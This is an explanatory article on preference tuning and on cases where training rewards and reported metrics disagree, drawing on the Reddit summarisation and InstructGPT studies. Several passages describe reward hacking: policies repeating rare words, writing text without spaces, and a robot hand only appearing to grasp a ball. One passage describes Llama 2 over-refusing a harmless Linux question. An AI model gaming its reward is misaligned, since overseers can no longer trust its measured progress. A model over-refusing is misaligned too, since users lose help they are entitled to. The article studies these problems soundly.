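# When the reported metric and the training objective disagree in alignment papers

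## How preference tuning works and how its results are scored

In *CogEvol* (2026), a study of language models that generate learning environments, the automatic score used as the training reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 over a sample of generated pages. Human raters gave the same pages an average of 0.25.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT were tuned this way.

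A paper on preference tuning nearly always involves two numbers. The training signal is the quantity that tuning increases, and the reported metric is the paper's evidence that the tuned model is better. Both are proxies for a target quality, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the correctness and safety of an answer, that nobody can measure directly on millions of answers. When the two numbers disagree, it is hard to decide which to believe without knowing how each is produced.

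### From comparisons to a tuned model

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a three-part system in which people state preferences, a reward model learns to predict them, and the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to get high scores from the reward model.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, where they take a model trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text and train it further on good example answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this teaches the model to copy good behaviour without specifying what makes it good. For example, the training data contains good summaries but no definition of a good summary. RLHF is an attempt to infer what makes an answer good from people's choices.

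Developers collect those choices by having the fine-tuned model write two or more answers to each prompt and asking labellers which they prefer. Choosing is easier than grading on an absolute scale, and it yields more data, since ranking four answers gives six pairs.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score and only the gap between two scores matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula for the probability of a preference that is equivalent to

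$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r^*$ is the hidden score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

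The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that estimates $r^*$. Often it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The loss falls as the model scores winners further above losers. Since only differences enter, adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models do not share a scale. Nor do reward models predict choices all that well: Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put their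 usual maximum accuracy on held-out comparisons at 60–75%.

The policy then learns to maximise reward minus beta times KL:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and the answers that the policy writes to them. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives each answer $y$ a probability. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that tuning started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The constant $\beta$ sets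 the strength of the KL penalty. The reward model was trained on answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores are less reliable for answers very different from those. Without a penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was long the standard algorithm for this step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) uses groups of eight. The reward can come from a reward model, a program that runs tests on code, or a language model that grades answers.

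Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward that any policy implies, namely $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is

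$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the policy's own log ratio for an answer. This is the reward model's loss with $\beta s_\theta$ in place of the score, and every other symbol keeps its meaning. Training raises the probability of winners relative to losers and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The training signal is now a loss over a fixed set of comparisons, and no separate reward model scores the new answers that the policy writes along the way.

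### Four kinds of reported metric

A reference-overlap metric, such as ROUGE for summaries or BLEU for translations, counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a human-written reference. It takes little compute and gives the same score every time, but it doesn't measure meaning. If the reference is "The council rejected the plan", then "The council approved the plan" matches four of the five words, while the accurate paraphrase "Councillors voted the proposal down" matches only one.

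Automatic judges are language models instructed to grade an answer or choose the better of two. Papers often turn the choices into a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Lambert and Calandra trace the rise of such tests to chat, where scores on older benchmarks did not correlate well with performance. Judges assess meaning, but they can score answers too high. Fetanat found that a strong judge scored two models about 5 to 9 points higher on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, than running their code did.

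A reward model can also serve as an evaluator. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, tracks the training reward, a reward-model score on held-out prompts, and the average length of the answers. Held-out prompts help detect overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on others. Detecting overoptimisation, where the training signal is optimised past the point at which target quality starts to fall, takes a different scorer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimised policy really has improved at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy was never quite right.

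Ground-truth benchmarks avoid preference judgements. A maths problem has a known answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. These scores are often the safest kind, but they depend on marking software that can itself be wrong. Fetanat audited the study's own code scorer and found that it had never called HumanEval's test function, and that the tests for another dataset were in the file but never ran. Every defect could only turn a failure into a pass. Fetanat withheld the affected results and dropped three models that had trained on the faulty reward.

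Human rating comes closest to measuring the target quality, but it costs the most. The people who rate the finished model may not be the people whose choices trained the reward model, so, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, "human preference" can refer to different quantities in training and evaluation. Authors also choose the prompts and, Lambert and Calandra complain, often don't release them. Raters can judge only what they notice. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball.

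### Objective mismatch and Goodhart's law

In 2023 Lambert and Calandra called the general problem objective mismatch. They took the phrase from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its surroundings and acts on the predictions, but the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. They argued that in RLHF the reward model, the policy and the evaluation have no numerical link, and that researchers only assume the three are correlated.

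They describe a link between each pair. For the link between reward model and policy, they warn that teams habitually treat a rising reward as progress, and so use extra computation to look for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps going up. For the link between reward model and evaluation, they question whether the preference data resemble what users will ask for. The link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the problem in their view, but mismatch is easiest to see there because anyone can plot one against the other.

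*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that training curves alone can be badly misleading. Reward and KL divergence, the metrics usually monitored, can both look healthy while the answers get worse, because neither measures quality independently of the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues make a similar point formally. The tuned model is meant to beat the original on the true reward, but researchers can only verify that it does so on the estimated reward, which may be a poor guide if the estimate is wrong for the answers in question. DPO eases the problem at one of the three links by tying the reward model to the policy, but it leaves the choice of preference data and the evaluation unchanged.

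*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that argues the links are weak but does not measure how weak they are or settle who is at fault when one breaks. One of its examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program. The 2023 paper presents such refusals as signs of a reward model that overvalues cautious phrases. Lambert's later book is more careful, calling it inaccurate to blame the training method because the developers' own data guidelines determined the balance between safety and other abilities. If so, the reward may have measured roughly what the developers asked for.

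Goodhart's law is the older, broader idea behind this. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control the outcome. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

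Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional variant, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. In the extremal variant, selection leads to cases where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. In the causal variant, someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of long answers, which tend to be good because they are informative, so a policy that learns only to write longer answers doesn't make them better. In the adversarial variant, another agent manipulates the measure to serve its own goals.

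### Four readings of a disagreement

When a paper's training signal and its reported metric disagree, the metric may be poor. A poor metric can miss real progress, as a word-overlap score would if a model learned to write sentences like the one about councillors above, or it can show progress that didn't happen, as Fetanat's faulty test runner did.

The training signal may be poor, and the policy may have found ways to raise it without improving the target quality. This is usually called reward hacking, and when it happens, a reported metric that doesn't rise is accurate. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model's training causes it to reward them.

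The two numbers may also disagree because they accurately measure different things. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single policy that takes its priorities from the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They aim to trace the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs from which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A policy that moves along that front towards harmlessness loses some helpfulness, so an accurate harmlessness reward goes up while an accurate helpfulness metric goes down. The drop in helpfulness is then a real side effect rather than a measurement problem, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

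The difference may also be noise. Fetanat trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and gave the same saved answers to several scorers. A problem counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one of 32 answers. On maths, all five scorers showed gains of 28 to 33 percentage points, and their results for any one trained model differed by at most 1.1 points. On code, the starting model already scored above 95% with two automatic judges, and the gains across three training runs were between 0.24 and 1.43 points, or one to six of the 421 test problems. Two of the runs differed only in their random seed. Their gains were 0.48 and 1.43 points with the weaker judge, and 0.71 points each with the stronger one. All the estimates are positive, so a paper with one run and one judge could have reported an improvement. Fetanat leaves open whether the code gains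 are real, which seems right.

When the metric and the training objective disagree, it makes sense to rule out noise first, since there may be nothing to explain. Telling the other explanations apart usually takes evidence beyond the two numbers in dispute. In *CogEvol*, for example, the averages were far apart, at 0.54 and 0.25, but the reward and the human raters ranked the pages in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.749. The reward therefore seems usable for ranking pages but a poor measure of how good they are. The choice of correlation also matters. When the developers revised the judge's prompts, the rank correlation rose slightly, from 0.741 to 0.749, while the linear correlation fell from 0.715 to 0.675.

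### Why agreement can prove little

Two numbers may agree because they contain the same errors, so their agreement can be less reassuring than it looks. A small model shows how large this effect can be.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let an answer's true quality be $q$ and its proxy score be $q + e$, where $e$ is the reward model's error. Suppose $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao and colleagues use this kind of setup, quality plus independent noise, as their simplest illustration of regressional Goodhart.

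The proxy has variance $1 + 1 = 2$, so its standard deviation is about 1.414. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so if we pick the best of 16 answers by proxy score, the winner's proxy score averages $1.766 \times 1.414 \approx 2.50$. Quality and error contribute to that score in proportion to their variances, which are equal here. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.25, and its error averages the other 1.25.

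Two evaluators then score the winner, each using a metric equal to $q$ plus an error with standard deviation 1. The first evaluator's error is independent of the reward model's. The second evaluator's error has a correlation of 0.75 with the reward model's, so on average its score includes three quarters of the 1.25 that the winner gained by luck, or about 0.94.

| Quantity | Average for the winning answer |
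|---|---|
| Proxy score, $q + e$ | 2.50 |
| True quality, $q$ | 1.25 |
| Metric with independent error | 1.25 |
| Metric whose error correlates 0.75 with the proxy's | 2.19 |

A reader who sees only the proxy and one metric will probably misread both cases. When the proxy is 2.50 and the independent metric is 1.25, the metric is exactly right on average, but the gap makes it look as if the gain failed to carry over. The related metric, at 2.19, overstates the quality by three quarters, yet it appears to confirm the proxy. Testing the two metrics on ordinary answers, before any selection, would not expose the bad one, because both have a correlation of about 0.71 with true quality there. They differ in their correlation with the proxy, which is 0.50 for the independent metric and 0.875 for the related one.

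In general the metric equals $1.25 \times (1 + \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. At $\rho = 1$ it equals the proxy score. This is the case in *CogEvol*, which uses one reward both to train the model and to score the benchmark, so its developers also needed human ratings. The gap those ratings revealed may, however, be due more to a lenient judge than to selection. Translation researchers call the wider problem metric interference, which means using the same or a related metric both to shape a model's outputs and to evaluate them. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human labellers, note a related limitation of their experiments. Reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results might not transfer to the real setting.

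In this simple noise model of selection among answers from a fixed policy, more selection always helps. Going from 16 answers to 32 raises the winner's average quality from 1.25 to about 1.46, and half of every gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality. Actual training can do worse because heavy optimisation changes the correlation between the proxy and quality. Gao and colleagues found that their stand-in for true reward rose and then fell as the proxy kept climbing, which the noise model cannot produce. They attribute this mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

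How badly over-optimising a proxy can turn out depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the extreme errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse the effect of the KL penalty. If extreme errors are as rare as in a bell curve and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit. If extreme errors are common enough, some policies can reach any reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than it. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have the rarer kind of extreme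 errors. However, error and quality seem not to be independent in practice, as the worked example also assumes they are.

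## Summaries trained on human choices and scored by word overlap

A text can have many good summaries, so training a model to write them requires a way to score different wordings. One of the most common metrics has been ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. In 2020 a team at OpenAI tuned models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. People clearly preferred the tuned models' summaries to those from models trained only to imitate human-written summaries, but the tuned models scored slightly lower on ROUGE.

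### How ROUGE is computed

The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced four versions of the measure, and two of them matter here. ROUGE-N compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{g_n\in s}\text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{g_n\in s}\text{Count}(g_n)}$$

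Here $S$ is the set of reference summaries and $g_n$ is an n-gram in one of them. The denominator counts all the n-grams in the references, and the numerator counts those that also occur in the model's summary, so the ratio is the summary's recall. Recall alone rewards long summaries, so papers often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the summary's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE-L is similar but uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

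Suppose the reference summary of a Reddit post is "My landlord kept my deposit and I want it back". The F1 scores of two candidate summaries would be:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord and I want my deposit back" | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "The property owner refuses to refund my security payment, so how do I recover it?" | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

All eight words of the first candidate occur in the ten-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, but it puts the landlord on the wrong side of the dispute. The second candidate summarizes the story correctly but shares only "my", "I" and "it" with the reference.

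In the slides that presented ROUGE, Lin (2004) pointed out that ROUGE-N gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score against the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.50 because it takes account of word order.

### Training on ROUGE, then on people

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward. Its dataset was CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles whose reference summaries are the highlights the news sites published with them. One model learned to predict the reference summaries word by word. A second started from the first and trained on the ROUGE-L reward alone, and a third trained on a mixture of the two objectives. Raters then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

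| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of a report on a Formula One race begins sensibly but ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the same article scored 41.58 and 44.00. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

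The paper's abstract gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model", and the next sentence reports that people found "our model" to write better summaries, but these are two different models. The pure-reward model scored 41.16, and raters liked it least. The good ratings went to the mixed model, which scored 39.87. The tables make this clear, but a reader of the abstract would credit one model with both results. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the pure-reward model out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

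Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a reward model trained on human choices. Labellers picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for each of two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who posted them. The tuned model had lower ROUGE scores than a supervised baseline, with 11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit posts and 28.7 against 31.1 on news. Labellers still preferred it to the baseline on 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles.

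The tuned model was mostly copying, so its results don't establish that ROUGE had missed a large improvement. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Copying did make it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset, they found 26 of the tuned model's accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, against 8 and 19 for the baseline. But labellers also preferred the copied sentences to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some labellers were just checking whether a summary was copied, because that is quick.

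Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose choices trained it, because any shortcut those people take raises both the training signal and the reported metric. ROUGE didn't help reveal the problem either, since a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source scored about as well as the supervised model.

### The Reddit experiment

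In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to get better labels. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening sentences of a news article summarizes it too well. They kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts, and about two thirds of these are about relationships. They chose posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reduce the effect of length. They defined a summary's quality as how faithfully, in their own judgment, it conveys the post in under 48 tokens to someone who can't read the post.

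The researchers recruited labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour and trained them before they started. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. The labeller then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, gave feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

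On pairs of summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B), labellers made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labellers matched them about as well as could be expected. Labellers matched researchers much less closely in the earlier project, where researchers choosing among four Reddit summaries agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their labellers only 46%.

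Stiennon and colleagues repeated the usual RLHF steps, with PPO, over several rounds. In each round they added comparisons between summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model and the references, and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. Ziegler and colleagues had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained and often discovered bad ones too late. Stiennon and colleagues worked in large batches instead, though they admit choosing which policies to sample from as they went along.

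Labellers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summary to the reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. A 6.7B feedback model did better still. Labellers gave the top mark of 7 for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the references.

It is less clear how much of the 18-point gap is due to preference tuning itself. The feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling, while the supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. A fairer baseline would imitate summaries that labellers had spent as many hours writing, but the team judged that too expensive. The gap therefore shows that the whole procedure beats imitating Reddit users, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the better data.

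Length also accounts for some of the gain, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. The team corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the labeller's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates how often each model would win if the lengths were equal. The correction lowered the feedback models' win rates against the references by about five percentage points, which left the 6.7B model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. A full correction may be too harsh, since a longer summary within the limit can cover more of the post, and labellers saw the biggest improvement in coverage.

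### Where ROUGE lost track of quality

The team also tested how well various automatic measures predict a labeller's choice between two summaries by the same model. Their results for the 6.7B models were:

| Predictor of a labeller's choice | Supervised model's summaries | Feedback model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
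| Picking the longer summary | 57% | 56% |

ROUGE was already a weak predictor of which summary people would prefer, no better than picking the longer one. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance.

Part of the fall from 57% to 50% is probably because the feedback model's summaries are harder to tell apart. Two labellers agreed on them only 60% of the time, which is half as far above chance as before. If ROUGE's agreement with labellers had also moved halfway to chance, it would have been about 53.5%. The measured value was 49.9%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so it was less than two standard errors below that. Taken alone, the fall is suggestive rather than conclusive.

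Comparisons between models are better evidence. On Reddit posts, the feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, although the labellers ranked them higher. The ROUGE ranking reversed at higher temperatures, which make the choice of each word more random, but the team's main human evaluations used temperature zero, where all the models performed best. When the team tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, the feedback models ranked higher than the supervised ones both on ROUGE and among the labellers.

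Stiennon and colleagues then used ROUGE as a target. They applied best-of-$n$ sampling to the 1.3B supervised model, drawing up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and had labellers judge the selected summaries. Selection by ROUGE reached its best result with fewer samples than selection by any of three reward models, and that result was substantially worse, even though ROUGE is computed using the human-written reference, which the reward models never see.

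ROUGE failed for Paulus and colleagues because their model was trained on it, but here it ranked the feedback models wrongly even though none of them had been trained on it. One likely reason is that better models make different mistakes. A weak model may write garbled or off-topic summaries, which share few words with the reference. Once nearly every summary is fluent and on topic, the remaining differences are in whether it gets right who did what to whom and includes the details that matter, and word overlap barely measures either. For example, swapping the roles of the people in a summary leaves most of its words unchanged, but the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher than the swapped version 97% of the time.

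Similarity to a reference is also a reasonable measure of quality only while the reference is better than the model's summary. If people already prefer the model's summary to the reference 61% of the time, further improvement will often mean moving away from the reference, which lowers the ROUGE score.

Some reference summaries are bad. In this project too, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its published highlights, so the researchers checked 143 of those comparisons. They looked closely at the 20 in which the labeller had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editors had written for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article.

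This suggests that the 2019 study's labellers may have been partly right to prefer copied sentences in news summaries. That preference is harder to defend on Reddit posts, where they chose the first three sentences over the reference summary 97% of the time, whereas the better-trained labellers of 2020 rated simple copying poorly. The 2020 team had filtered out weak references, which may explain some of the difference.

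### The reward model fails under pressure too

Reporting the reward model's score instead would also have been unsafe. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different KL penalties. With light tuning, labellers liked the summaries more. With further tuning, their approval fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their preferences. A paper that reported only the reward would have shown steady progress throughout. The team's final policies stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18 from the supervised model, while the sample summaries they published to illustrate overoptimisation come from a policy at 250. Gao and colleagues later mapped this pattern of rise and fall in detail.

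Some faults in the reward models were visible before any tuning. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7B reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about three quarters of the time. On posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, which don't ask for advice, the 1.3B reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end.

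Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the experiment with open models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, using four random seeds per size. They report ROUGE only for the supervised models, where it rises with model size. For the tuned models they report a win rate against the references, judged by GPT-3.5. Their best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time, and the tuned models beat the supervised ones at every summary length. The win rate rose with summary length, and they could not tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased toward long summaries or the longer ones were better.

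Two of the four 1B runs reached a higher reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Those two policies had learned to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

GPT-3.5 is an imperfect judge for the small models. It agreed with the 1B reward models on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, even though those reward models matched human labels 63% of the time. For the 2.8B reward models, its agreement rose to 73%, while their accuracy on human labels rose only to 67%, and it isn't obvious why. In this case, though, the summaries are clearly broken even without GPT-3.5's judgment. ROUGE is too crude to rank good summaries, but it would almost certainly have caught these, because it treats a run of letters without spaces as a single word, which no reference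 contains.

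## InstructGPT: preferred by raters, lower on some academic benchmarks

When ROUGE scores conflicted with careful labellers' judgements of summaries, it was reasonable to side with the labellers. In OpenAI's next project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used much the same procedure to train GPT-3 to follow instructions of all kinds, and called the result InstructGPT. People strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but the first version of the training lowered scores on several academic benchmarks. This conflict is harder to settle in the raters' favour, because most of those benchmarks have known answers.

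### What people preferred

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the supervised stage, then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model had 6B parameters, and the team used PPO to tune policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters.

Labellers compared outputs on prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

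Many of the raters had also labelled the training data, but a second group who had not done so had similar preferences. Labellers were instructed to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, they found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

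The team also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public academic tasks rewritten as instructions. They trained each model on about a million examples and kept the version that the reward model scored highest, which should, if anything, have made labellers more likely to prefer its outputs. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% against the 175B supervised model, compared with 29.8% for FLAN and 26.8% for T0 against the same baseline.

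Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what the collections contain. Academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customer requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. If training on benchmark-like tasks helps these customers so little, benchmark scores are probably a poor guide to their satisfaction.

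### Which scores fell

The table gives few-shot scores for the 175B models. PPO-ptx is the modified procedure that produced the final InstructGPT models.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
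| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Not everything fell. RTE improved, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75% with PPO. (The paper's full results also list identical ROUGE-L scores for two summarization datasets across all twelve models. That is almost certainly a copying error, so neither row is much use.)

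Some of the losses may come from the style of the answers. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC score an answer by its word overlap with a short target. In one DROP example, the target is "25 to 44". The answer "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is also correct, but its F1 score would be 0.6. A model that has learned to please people by answering in full sentences will lose points on these benchmarks.

Some of the loss looks like a real loss of ability rather than a change in answer style. Worked examples show the model how short an answer should be, so they should remove most of a loss caused by style. They about halve the loss on DROP, from 14.5 points to 7.5, but on SQuADv2 they only reduce it from 20.6 points to 17.8. HellaSwag's score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the given endings, so wordy answers can't explain the drop there.

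It's also unclear how much of the loss came from preference tuning. Without worked examples, the supervised model had already fallen from GPT-3's 27.5 on DROP to 15.8, and the PPO model was only a little lower at 13.1. But this comparison isn't exact, because the PPO models started from separate supervised models that were trained for less time. On SQuADv2 and translation, the PPO model scored far below the supervised one.

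### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term originally covered more than lost benchmark points. The EA Forum's page on the term defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one, and its reading list includes a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky about added development time. The concern is that a high tax gives people a reason to use unaligned but more capable systems.

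In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax as a loss of performance. For this test they gave models a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, without any preference tuning. The prompt made small models worse at programming problems but made the 13B and 52B models better, so they wrote of "taxes/bonuses". They cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

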